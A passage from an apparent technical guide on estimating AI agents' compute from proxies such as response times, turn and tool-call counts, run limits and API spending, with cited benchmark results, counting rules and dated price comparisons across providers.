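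Providers don't always process a request at the tier the customer chose. OpenAI may send some traffic to standard processing if a customer's use of fast mode grows too quickly. Anthropic's usage record has a field showing which speed applied, which is worth saving with the timestamps.

Even on one tier, response times change with the provider's load. Bian and colleagues sent the same prompts to several APIs once an hour for five days in July 2025, with up to 512 output tokens. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.5 and 449.9 seconds, a 69-fold range. That range depends on extreme values, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is a better measure of the spread. It was 3.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 36.8% for GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1-70B, it varied with the customer's location, from 42.6% in South Carolina to 135.2% in Wisconsin. These models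 are old and services may have become steadier, but repeating the experiment on a current model would cost little.

Response times can also stay steady while the compute used falls. Demand follows daily and weekly cycles, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) lists ways a provider might keep latency down at busy times, such as shortening prompts or sending requests to compressed models. If response times instead form two clusters, the service may be switching between models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* treats such patterns only as supporting evidence, since they don't directly show what happened on the server.

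### A protocol for timing runs

Artificial Analysis provides a useful template for comparing services. It sends the same prompts to every service in a run, repeats the benchmark every six hours, takes the median within each run and averages the medians over five days.

1. Fix the model version, effort level, service tier, display setting, output limit and client location. Either allow caching in every run or prevent it in every run.
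2. Turn streaming on and automatic retries off. Log the time of sending, the first event, the start and end of any reasoning block, the first and last pieces of text, and completion. Save the usage record, request ID and service tier with these times.
3. Run each setting at least 20 times, spread over the day and over several days. Alternate the settings within each session, so that both meet similar load.
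4. Record tool time and failed requests separately.
5. Report the median and spread, the number of runs, the dates and hours, and the rule for handling failures.

With a few dozen runs, the 10th and 90th percentiles are a reasonable way to report the spread. Li and colleagues recommend publishing the 50th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, but the 99th is unreliable without hundreds of runs. A report entry might read "median 132 seconds, 10th to 90th percentile 104 to 215, 40 runs over five days, standard tier, tool time excluded".

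Whether to remove outliers depends on the purpose. *The Real Cost of Context* removed them, which makes sense for estimating typical computation because a very slow response often means the request waited in a queue. An evaluator who wants to know how long users wait should keep them, since users experience those delays too.

### Uses of elapsed time

Elapsed time directly measures how long the user waits, so no conversion is necessary. For an interactive product, the time to first answer token and the time to completion may matter more than the amount of computation used.

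Elapsed time can also show large changes in work within one service, such as the effect of raising the effort level. The smallest detectable change depends on how much times vary between runs. With 20 independent runs per setting, average times must differ by about twice the standard error of the difference to stand out from chance. That is roughly 23% at the variation Bian and colleagues found for GPT-4o, and 86% at the variation they found for Llama-3.1-70B. Runs from the same busy hour aren't independent, so the real thresholds would be higher. If there is a usage record, it can show whether a longer time came with more tokens.

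Comparisons between services are much less informative about compute, because differences in chips, load and model size all affect the time. Even a large difference between two agents has to be explained with other data. *Your agents are not time aware*, a test posted on the forum LessWrong, found that Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 85 minutes per task and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, each in its developer's coding tool. The models generated 62 and 81 tokens per second, which could explain a factor of only about 1.3 in the nearly fivefold difference. More than 80% of the time went on thinking and generation rather than tools. The post attributes the gap to effort and to the software around the models, with Claude's software generally taking 2.5 times as many turns.

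## Turns, tool calls and run limits as proxies

Each call to the model in an agent's run is a turn. The agent program (the software around the model) starts every turn, so its log usually gives an exact count even if nobody saved the usage records. Some published evaluations state a cap on turns or hours but no token figure. Turn counts and caps are easy to get, but the work in a turn varies greatly, and a cap gives only the maximum number of turns or hours a run could have used.

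### Counting rules

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The logs contain about 357,000 model calls and 433,000 tool calls. Each user instruction led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The median was 2 tool calls, so a minority of long runs account for most of the activity.

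The two counts differ because a model can request several tools or none in one call. The table gives a workable rule for each event.

| Event | Model calls | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers without using a tool | 1 | 0 |
| The model requests three searches at once | 1 | 3 |
| The model starts a sub-agent, which makes 12 model calls and 15 tool calls | 1 + 12 | 1 + 15 |
| The server rejects a request and the client sends it again | 1, plus a failed attempt listed separately | 0 |
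| The program can't parse the model's reply and asks again | 2 | 0 |
| The model summarises its history to free up space | 1 | 0 |

Retries need different treatment depending on what failed. A request that the server rejects at once uses almost no model compute, but a reply that the program can't parse uses as much as a usable one.

An evaluator who counts only the main agent's turns misses the compute used by sub-agents, which are agents that the main agent starts for part of the task. The main log may list a sub-agent as a single tool call. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of coding agents, sub-agent calls averaged about 18 seconds, compared with 4 to 6 seconds for shell commands.

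Compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, also uses model calls. The agent program does this when the history approaches the model's limit, and the model usually has to read the whole history to write the summary. The next turn starts from a much shorter context, so two neighbouring turns can differ greatly in input. Zhu and colleagues identified compactions in 9.7% of sessions, with an average of 3.7 in each of those sessions.

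Published counting rules vary. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares 27 models, includes turns without a tool call when it calculates tool calls per turn. Leaving them out would raise the ratio. *FlowPlan* (2026) adds up tokens from every model call a method makes, including separate calls for finding the relevant code or reflecting on an attempt. This rule is safer for estimating compute because omitting those calls would make a method that relies on them appear to use less compute than it does.

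### How much work one call can contain

An agent might write 50 tokens in one turn to check whether a program has finished, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning in another. Each counts as one turn, but generating the second output takes at least 1,000 times as many FLOP.

Everyday use is less extreme but still varied. In the *TraceLab* data, Codex often produced outputs of around 40 tokens, mostly when it was waiting for a command or interrupting one. The table shows how much turns differed in output and in new input (input the model could not read from the cache).

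| Tokens per turn | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, output | 252 | 6,571 |
| Codex, output | 184 | 3,508 |
| Claude Code, new input | 857 | 232,206 |
| Codex, new input | 886 | 121,009 |

A Claude Code turn at the 99th percentile processed about 270 times as much new input as the median turn. Many of the largest inputs came at the start of a session or after the cache had expired.

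The agent's design also changes what a call contains. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran five designs on an open model with 8 billion parameters. The designs that used tools averaged 9.2 times as many model calls as a design that reasoned in a single call. Most of them wrote less per call because they spread the work over several calls, so their total output didn't rise by the same factor. A design that searched a tree of possible actions averaged 71 calls per task, and its calls often produced more output because each one generated several candidate actions.

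A tool can also run a language model. In Kim and colleagues' programming benchmark, the tool that generated tests used a model on the same GPU. Tools hosted by a provider could also use a model, for example to summarise web pages before returning them. The customer's log may show one search but not the extra model calls. If it is unclear from the documentation whether the usage record covers these calls, the evaluator should list the tool's model compute as unknown.

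### The tools' own compute

Running code, searching files and loading web pages also take compute, mostly on CPUs. An evaluator who hosts the tools can measure this compute directly, since the operating system records the CPU time each program uses. It belongs in a separate entry from the model's compute, because a CPU-second and an accelerator-second are not interchangeable.

*AgentLens* (2026) divides CPU time by elapsed time for each tool call. The highest median among the agent programs it tested was 1.41, meaning the tool kept about 1.4 processor cores busy. At that rate, 30 commands of 5 seconds each would use about 210 CPU-seconds. The same kind of command can use a different amount of CPU time in another agent program, which may start helper processes or add work around the command. The evaluator should therefore measure the whole tool call rather than look up a standard CPU time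 for "run Python".

The number of tool calls is a poor measure of the time spent on tools. Kim and colleagues found that calls to a shopping site hosted on the same machine took about 20 milliseconds each, while Wikipedia searches took 1.2 seconds. In the *TraceLab* data, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools.

The split of time between model and tools varies just as widely. The model took 71% to 98% of the run time in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), 69% on average in Kim and colleagues' tests, and 41% of the response time in everyday coding. In *AgentCgroup* it took 40% to 45%, partly because that study included the time to start the agent and its container. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), tools and their environments took the largest share of the time, or nearly the largest, in 5 of 10 applications. A fixed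 correction for tool time would therefore be unreliable.

While a tool runs, the provider's chips can serve other customers, so tool time normally adds nothing to the model's accelerator-seconds. Slow tools can still tie up GPU memory, however. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) notes that long gaps between model calls may keep the agent's stored context there for longer.

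### How scores rise with the token budget

The best evidence on run limits comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models much larger budgets than usual and recorded how scores changed as the tokens accumulated. The study covers 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between April 2025 and April 2026, and seven benchmarks:

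- TerminalBench (tasks on a command line)
- SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering)
- FrontierMath (advanced mathematics)
- Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge)
- HealthBench (medical conversations)
- a set of short hacking challenges
- The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network)

Six of the models were tested on the first five benchmarks under identical conditions. The two cybersecurity benchmarks reuse earlier AISI data, collected in a similar way from ten and five models respectively.

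Each model had five runs per task in each condition. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission, either whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, a partial score. In the other, the program only confirmed that it had saved the answer. Models could keep submitting answers, and the program summarised the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A run could end early if a separate model judged that the agent was repeating the same answer.

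The budgets counted all the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test, including history that the agent resent on later turns. They therefore measured total tokens rather than newly processed ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each full budget with the score at the highest limit typical of published evaluations.

| Benchmark | Typical limit, in tokens | Full budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
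|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets. TerminalBench's gain was small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%, and its score was still rising about as fast per tenfold step as FrontierMath's. These figures are averages, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the reported variation was nearly as large as the gain. The FrontierMath set also had only 12 problems.

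McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as levelled off if, over the last doubling of the budget, it grew at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By that test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on the hacking challenges at 50 million and three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while newer ones generally kept improving to larger budgets.

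Newer models solved more tasks and, on most benchmarks, did so more reliably. They also used fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in that analysis. A comparison at a small budget can therefore understate how much better a new model is.

These curves count a run as successful once any of its submissions is correct (on HealthBench, they use the best score so far). This method is optimistic for the condition without feedback, where a real user wouldn't know which answer to choose. When the team scored only the first or last submission in that condition, results fell on most benchmarks. The study also used only one fairly simple agent program, so a plateau may be caused by the program rather than the model.

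The study also shows why a budget is a poor estimate of the compute a run used. Without feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench runs used up their token budgets, but on the other four benchmarks the share was between 0% and 7.9%, and no HealthBench run used its full 10 million tokens. The runs that stopped early did so because the model kept giving the same answer.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with caps on the number of iterations. As they raised the cap, the average time per task levelled off, but the 95th percentile kept rising linearly because a few tasks used every iteration available. A cap can therefore help estimate the length of the longest runs, but it is a poor guide to the typical run.

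### Converting time limits and turn caps into tokens

Published TerminalBench evaluations limit time, and published SWE-Bench Pro evaluations limit turns. To compare these limits with token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues measured the total tokens the model had used in each of their own runs when the published limit would have applied. They averaged these totals over tasks and runs for each model, then took the median across models.

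| Published limit | Tokens used by then | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench, 10 minutes | About 1 million | About 100,000 per minute |
| TerminalBench, 3.3 hours | 7.3 million | 37,000 per minute |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns | 473,000 | 9,500 per turn |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns | 16 million | 64,000 per turn |

Neither limit converts into tokens at a constant rate. Raising the time limit from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours multiplies the time allowed by 20 but the tokens used by only about 7. Many runs probably finished well before 3.3 hours, so the extra time added nothing to their token totals.

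Scaling by the number of turns, by contrast, underestimates the growth in tokens. Five times as many turns came with 34 times as many tokens, largely because each turn re-sends the earlier history. If every turn added the same amount of text, total tokens would grow at most with the square of the number of turns, or 25-fold. The larger increase suggests that later turns added more text, or that the two medians reflect different models. With caching, the FLOP would probably rise less than 34-fold.

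Because the relationship is non-linear, the token estimate for a limit between the two endpoints depends on the curve used. For a cap of 150 turns, a straight line between the endpoints gives 8.2 million tokens, while a power curve through the same points gives 5.2 million. A range of 5 to 8 million would account for the choice of curve but not for differences between models or runs.

The ends of the SWE-Bench Pro range, 473,000 and 16 million tokens, come from different caps, so the range is not an error bar. The published figures don't show how much runs varied under any one cap, and averaging within models before taking a median removes most of that variation. The published figures also apply only to one agent program and six models at high reasoning effort. The TerminalBench figures depend on API speed too, because a faster API processes more tokens in 10 minutes. The conversions can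 distinguish a limit equivalent to hundreds of thousands of tokens from one equivalent to tens of millions, but they can't show that one published run used twice as many tokens as another.

Sources often don't report a limit to convert. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards, which described 89 evaluation setups for these benchmarks. Of the sources, 69% gave no token limit, 93% gave no turn cap and 77% gave no time limit, though the evaluations may have had limits that the sources didn't mention. Also, 56% of the sources didn't say how many independent runs each task had, so readers couldn't work out the total compute even if they knew the limit on each run.

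### Human task time as a rough guide

If a source gives neither usage nor limits, the time a skilled person would need for the task may indicate the scale of the compute needed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares this time with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve each task. The data cover 211 software tasks from the evaluation organisation METR and 78 of AISI's hacking challenges.

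The tokens needed rose roughly in line with human time. The relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These figures rise faster than the formula implies. Under the formula, a 40-hour week would take 13 to 40 times as many tokens as an hour, not 1,000 times as many. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, the exponent is probably the better basis for an estimate, but only within the range of task lengths that the data cover.

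The fitted values are also lower than a typical run would use, because they are based on the successful run with the fewest tokens by any agent and leave out failures. AISI notes that tasks vary considerably around the trend and that the trend may not hold in other fields. In one of AISI's own results that fits the general pattern, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

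Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found a much weaker relationship. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, where experts had estimated how long each fix would take. The rank correlation between those estimates and the tokens used was 0.32, where 1 would mean that both put the problems in the same order. Of the problems rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

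The two findings are compatible. The SWE-bench ratings have only a few broad categories, with very few problems above four hours, and Bai and colleagues averaged over all runs, including failures. With the same amount of scatter, the trend would be easier to see over a much wider range of task lengths. Human time can help an evaluator set a budget for a group of tasks, but it is a poor guide to the tokens used on any one of them.

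### When counting calls works

Counting calls works best when the model, the tools and the agent program stay the same. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares five ways of running an agent, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is a useful test of call counting because it reports tokens and model calls per task, and dividing tokens by calls gives the tokens per call.

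| Benchmark | Lowest of the five methods | Highest of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several searches) | 2,136 | 2,736 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 1,165 | 1,661 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 712 | 978 |

Within a benchmark, the highest number of tokens per call is 1.3 to 1.4 times the lowest. Between benchmarks, the difference can be nearly fourfold, so comparing fact-checking with arithmetic by number of calls would be misleading. The tokens-per-call figures are approximate because the token counts are averages over three repetitions and the call counts come from only one.

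On HotPotQA, a method that criticises its own attempts and tries again made 4.2 times as many calls as the basic agent and used 5.1 times as many tokens. On FEVER, it made 3.8 times as many calls and used 5.3 times as many tokens. The call counts ranked the two methods correctly and roughly indicated the difference in token use, but they understated the token ratio by 17% on HotPotQA and 29% on FEVER.

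Some of the variation seems to come from calls missing from the log. Two of Simhadri's methods make three separate attempts and then use another model call to combine them. On HotPotQA, both have 12.9 recorded calls per task, about the same as three runs of the basic agent, so the combining call apparently wasn't counted. One of these methods used 27% more tokens than the other despite having the same number of recorded calls.

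The conditions also favoured the proxy. Simhadri turned reasoning off, limited each output to 512 tokens and allowed at most seven tool steps per attempt, so no call could become very long. Calls from a model that reasons at length would vary more.

Changing the model can break the relationship between these proxies and compute, even if everything else stays the same. Bai and colleagues ran every model in the same agent program, and Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained on problems all the models solved. Token use also varied when the same model attempted the same problem four times. The run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and some runs differed by a factor of up to 30.

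An evaluator with old logs but no usage records can calibrate the count with a pilot:

1. Run 30 or more similar tasks with the same model version, effort setting, tools, agent program and rule for summarising context, and save the usage records.
2. Plot newly processed input tokens and output tokens against the number of model calls, including calls by sub-agents. Total input needs a curve rather than a straight line, because of the re-sent history.
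3. Fit the relationship on half the tasks and predict the tokens for the other half.
4. Apply it to the old logs, using the prediction errors from step 3 as the range.

Suppose the pilot gives 600 output tokens per call and most predictions for the other half are within 40%. An old run with 80 calls would then have generated about 48,000 output tokens, with a likely range of 29,000 to 67,000. For new runs, it's better to save the tokens along with the counts. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) records turns, total tokens, elapsed time and whether the run reached its turn cap. The turn-cap record separates runs that finished from runs that the cap cut short.

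## Spending as a proxy

Published evaluations sometimes give a cost in dollars but no token counts. Cost is easy to record, and customers can check it against their accounts. But a bill combines several kinds of usage, each charged at a rate that the provider sets and can change at any time.

### The bill as a formula

A provider multiplies each kind of token by its own price and adds any fees for hosted tools:

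bill = fresh input × p₁ + cached input × p₂ + cache writes × p₃ + output × p₄ + tool fees

Fresh input is text processed without the cache and billed at the ordinary price. Output includes reasoning tokens. The token counts must not overlap, so an evaluator needs to know whether the provider's input field already includes cached tokens.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the earlier 50-turn agent run uses Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices listed in Anthropic's *Pricing* on 25 November 2026, and its cache never expires. Cache writes include the model's earlier output.

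| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 108,000 | $5.00 | $0.54 |
| Cached input | 2,842,000 | $0.20 | $0.57 |
| Output | 25,000 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | | | $1.61 |

Without a cache, all 2.95 million input tokens would cost $4 per million and the bill would be $12.30. Caching therefore cuts the bill by a factor of 7.6. In the earlier examples, caching cut FLOP by a factor of about 24 and energy by a factor of about 4, so the change in the bill matches neither.

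Part of this mismatch comes from the relative prices of input and output tokens. An output token costs five times as much as a fresh input token for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The 2N rule assigns both the same amount of arithmetic, but in the energy measurements used for the 50-turn run, an output token took about 35 times as much energy as an input token.

A total cost is hard to convert into tokens. At the standard prices for GPT-6.2 Astra on 21 November 2026, $100 would buy 2.5 million output tokens, 12.5 million fresh input tokens or 250 million cached ones. If a source gives only the $100 total, an evaluator can conclude that the model newly processed at most 12.5 million tokens, or 25 million if the source might have used the half-price batch service.

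### Price rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The table compares the three companies' rules. The OpenAI column uses the company's price list of 21 November 2026, except for the long-context rule, which comes from its September model page, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Anthropic column dates from 25 November. The Google column uses Gemini API prices from 15 August, before the release of Gemini 4.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
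|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input, relative to fresh input | 5% on GPT-6.2 models, 10% on GPT-6 Astra | 2.5% to 10%, depending on the model | 10% on Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Storing text in the cache | 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes, 2.5 times for 12 hours | 1.25 times for 5 minutes, 2 times for 1 hour | $0.50 per million tokens per hour on Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Batch service | Half price | Half price | Half price |
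| Faster service | Fast, 2 times the standard price; Ultrafast, 3 times on GPT-6.2 models | Fast, 2 times | Priority, 1.8 times |
| Long prompts | Over 272,000 tokens on GPT-6 Astra: input and cache 2 times, output 1.5 times | No surcharge on current models except Haiku 5.5, which costs 5 times as much over 100,000 tokens | Over 200,000 tokens on Gemini 3.1 Pro: input 2 times, output 1.5 times |
| Web search | $10 per 1,000 calls | $10 per 1,000 searches | 5,000 free per month on Gemini 3 models, then $14 per 1,000 |

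Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's newer models, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026. According to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a third-party guide, Argon has no surcharge for long prompts.

Long-context surcharges can sharply increase the price of a request even when the compute barely changes. On GPT-6 Astra, a request with 270,000 fresh input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $2.80. With 275,000 input tokens, it costs $5.65, about twice as much, because the higher prices apply to the whole request. The number of tokens processed rises by less than 2%.

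Tokens can have the same price but take different amounts of compute. Anthropic charges the same price per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one on most of its current models. In the earlier example model with 100 billion active parameters, the average token in the longer prompt would take about 6.5 times as much arithmetic as the average token in the shorter one. The difference would be smaller in models with more efficient attention.

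Tool fees also have thresholds. Anthropic gives each organisation 1,550 free hours of code execution per month and then charges $0.05 per hour for each container. It charges nothing extra for code execution in requests that include its recent web search or web fetch tools. At Google, one request can trigger several searches, and each counts towards the monthly allowance. Two identical evaluations can therefore cost different amounts if the first uses up the free allowance.

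### What a price includes besides compute

To estimate chip time from a price, an evaluator must convert the price into the provider's cost, then convert that cost into accelerator-seconds. If an accelerator costs the provider $2 per hour, $1 of spending corresponds to 900 accelerator-seconds when the provider spends 50 cents of it on chips, and 360 when it spends 20 cents. If the provider subsidises the service and spends $1.25 on chips, the figure is 2,250. None of the three price lists separates cost from margin, so an outside evaluator can't tell which case applies.

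Customers also pay for speed. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $20 in the batch service, $40 at the standard price, $80 in Fast mode and $120 in Ultrafast. On 1 March 2027, the Ultrafast price will rise to $240, twelve times the batch price. Faster service may well take more chip time per token, but the March increase is a scheduled price change and isn't evidence that Ultrafast will use more compute per token than before.

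Promotions also change the price without changing the compute used. Gemini 4 Argon had a promotional price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November 2026, and the price doubled the next day. Google Cloud gave this discount as credits on the customer's spending, so an evaluator has to say whether a reported cost is before or after credits. Gemini 3.7 Flash will double in price on 1 January 2027. Google also offers some Flash models free within usage limits and uses the customers' content to improve its products. A free request still uses compute, so its price can't be used to estimate that compute. A discounted price may still cover the provider's costs.

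Competition also affects prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compared prices of reasoning and non-reasoning models over four quarters and found that reasoning models cost an average of 31.5 times as much per input token. The ratio ranged from 83 in one quarter to 0.5 in the quarter when DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du concludes that the premium came from market power, since no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit and that the two models took similar compute to run, but Du shows neither. Still, the comparison shows how much prices for the same kind of service can differ.

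### An 80% price cut with no announced change of model

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the new prices as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which implies earlier prices of $1 and $6. A run that cost $100 in tokens on 29 July would have cost $20 the next day.

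OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the new price without mentioning a change to the model. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, still used the ID `gpt-5.6-luna` after the cut. OpenAI could still have changed the model without announcing it. AWS automatically applied the same cuts for customers using the models through Amazon's cloud, according to *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026).

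OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient serving and said it was passing the gains on to customers. The day before the cut, it reported in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that rewriting the software that runs on its chips had reduced serving costs by 20%, and that a better drafter for speculative decoding had made token generation more than 15% more efficient. It also said better load balancing had reduced costs "dramatically", but gave no figure.

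If the two published gains applied fully to Luna and multiplied together, its serving cost would fall by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). For an 80% price cut to leave the percentage margin unchanged, the other improvements would have to reduce the remaining cost by 71%. Load balancing might have done that, or OpenAI might have accepted a lower margin. The published figures aren't enough to tell which happened, partly because OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for Luna.

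Commercial reasons probably partly influenced the price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of its mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by only 20% and left the price of its most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged, although it described improvements to the whole serving system. Axios's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) cites pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models and customers' growing interest in price.

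Whichever explanation is right, FLOP probably changed far less than the price did, because load balancing saves chip time but leaves the model's arithmetic per token unchanged. An evaluator who used spending as a proxy would estimate that a Luna run took a fifth as much compute after 30 July as before, which is probably too low.

Efficiency can also change when the price doesn't. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster with the same weights, and its changelog mentions no price change. The causes of a price change are even harder to separate when the model changes too. GPT-6 Luna launched on 22 September at $0.10 per million input tokens, half the reduced price of GPT-5.6 Luna. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching, but GPT-6 Luna may also have a different number of active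 parameters.

### What one experiment found about costs per call

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured how much the cost of a call varies when the model and prices stay the same. On 18 July 2026, Moon sent Claude Sonnet 5 each of the 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition ten times, five with effort explicitly set to high and five with the effort setting omitted, for a total of 300 calls.

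| | Effort set to high | Effort omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
| Mean cost per call | $0.0803 | $0.0700 |
| Median cost | $0.0417 | $0.0409 |
| 95th percentile | $0.3174 | $0.2443 |
| Highest cost | $0.5865 | $0.5329 |

Calls with the explicit setting cost $0.01031 more on average, or about 15%, with a 95% interval of $0.00204 to $0.01974. Moon calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the 30 problems, keeping all the calls for each problem together because five calls on one problem provide less evidence than calls on five different problems. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher with the explicit setting, with an interval of −2.7 to +4.7 points. The experiment detected no difference in accuracy, but it couldn't rule out a useful gain.

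According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort when the setting is missing, so both groups of calls should have run at the same level, and comparing them does not test the effect of more thinking. The reasoning token counts are consistent with this. Reasoning tokens were used in 141 of the calls that set the effort explicitly and 140 of those that did not, with medians of 3,359 and about 3,134 tokens in those calls.

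The cause of the cost difference is unclear. The explicit call always came first in the queue, so changes in the service could have affected the two groups differently. A few expensive calls also had a large effect on the difference between the two means. On problem 11, the calls without a setting each cost $0.000648 and gave the same wrong answer. One call with the explicit setting got the answer right and cost $0.39, which accounts for about a quarter of the difference.

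The long tail was even more pronounced for Claude Fable 5, which Moon ran once per problem. The median call cost $0.10, but the most expensive cost $1.99, about 31% of the total for all 30 problems. An evaluator who ran only a few problems could easily miss such a call and underestimate the average.

Moon calculated each cost from the usage record and the price list, then compared the totals with the changes in the account balances. For the main session, which cost $29.71 across all the models tested, the two matched to the cent. This shows that the calculation used the right prices and left out no charges, but it doesn't independently confirm the provider's count of reasoning tokens.

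### When spending is the right measure

Spending is the natural measure of what a capability costs to use. A company deciding whether to automate a task, or a researcher asking who could afford an attack, needs to know the price a customer would pay. The provider's compute affects that price, but neither has to estimate the compute.

Customers can also audit spending more easily than most proxies. Since 4 August 2026, OpenAI's dashboards have let customers group usage and costs by API key, so an evaluator can give each experimental condition its own key and compare the charges with the logs. This can be harder when customers buy through another company's cloud. When a customer buys Claude through Anthropic's platform on AWS, the AWS bill combines all usage into one line, though Anthropic's console keeps the breakdown.

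Spending can also be summed across models and tools. Suppose an agent generates 200,000 output tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra and 2 million with GPT-6 Luna, and makes 50 web searches. At OpenAI's standard prices for November 2026, the Astra output costs $8, the Luna output costs $1, and the searches cost $0.50, for a total of $9.50 before input charges. Adding the tokens instead would give 2.2 million, 91% of them from the much cheaper Luna, and would leave out the searches.

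### Cost per correct answer

The cost per attempt can be misleading if models differ in how often they succeed. Cost per correct answer divides total spending, including spending on wrong answers, by the number of correct answers. Moon notes that this measure belongs to the same family as Cost-of-Pass, which Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025.

Suppose two models each attempt 100 problems.

| | Cost per attempt | Total cost | Correct | Cost per correct answer |
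|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.10 | $10 | 50 | $0.20 |
| Model B | $0.15 | $15 | 90 | $0.17 |

Model B costs 50% more per attempt but about 17% less per correct answer.

Cost per correct answer leaves out the cost of checking which answers are correct and of any harm from the wrong ones. It also doesn't mean a customer can buy a correct answer to any problem for that amount. If Model A always solves the same 50 problems and never the others, its cost per correct answer is still $0.20, but more attempts at the other 50 would be wasted. Problem 11 in Moon's experiment may be such a problem for calls without an effort setting, since all five of those calls gave the same wrong answer.

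The average cost per correct answer can also understate the cost of the last few. In Moon's study, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of the 30 problems at $0.025 per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at $0.216. Fable's total was $5.78 higher, or about $2.89 for each of its two additional correct answers. This figure is only illustrative, because each problem was attempted once and chance could easily explain a difference of two answers. The Terra prices also predate the July cut.

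### Keeping results usable after prices change

A dollar figure can become outdated within weeks. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-5.6 compares two models on BrowseComp, a benchmark of searches for obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a total cost of $33.27, 25 times the $1.33 that GPT-5.6 Luna cost to score 84.04%. The Luna figure used its launch price. If the whole $1.33 was for tokens, the same run would have cost about $0.27 at the lower price after 30 July. The GPT-5.5 run would then have cost 125 times as much as Luna's, even though both models used the same number of tokens as before.

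Evaluators can prevent this problem by publishing the quantities in the billing formula as well as the total. Readers can then apply one dated price list to every run, old or new. The evaluator should publish:

- fresh input, cached input, cache writes and output tokens, separately for each model
- how long each cache write was meant to last
- the number and type of hosted tool calls, with any container time
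- the service tier, the region and the dates of the runs
- the token counts of requests that passed a long-context threshold, since the surcharge applies to each request separately

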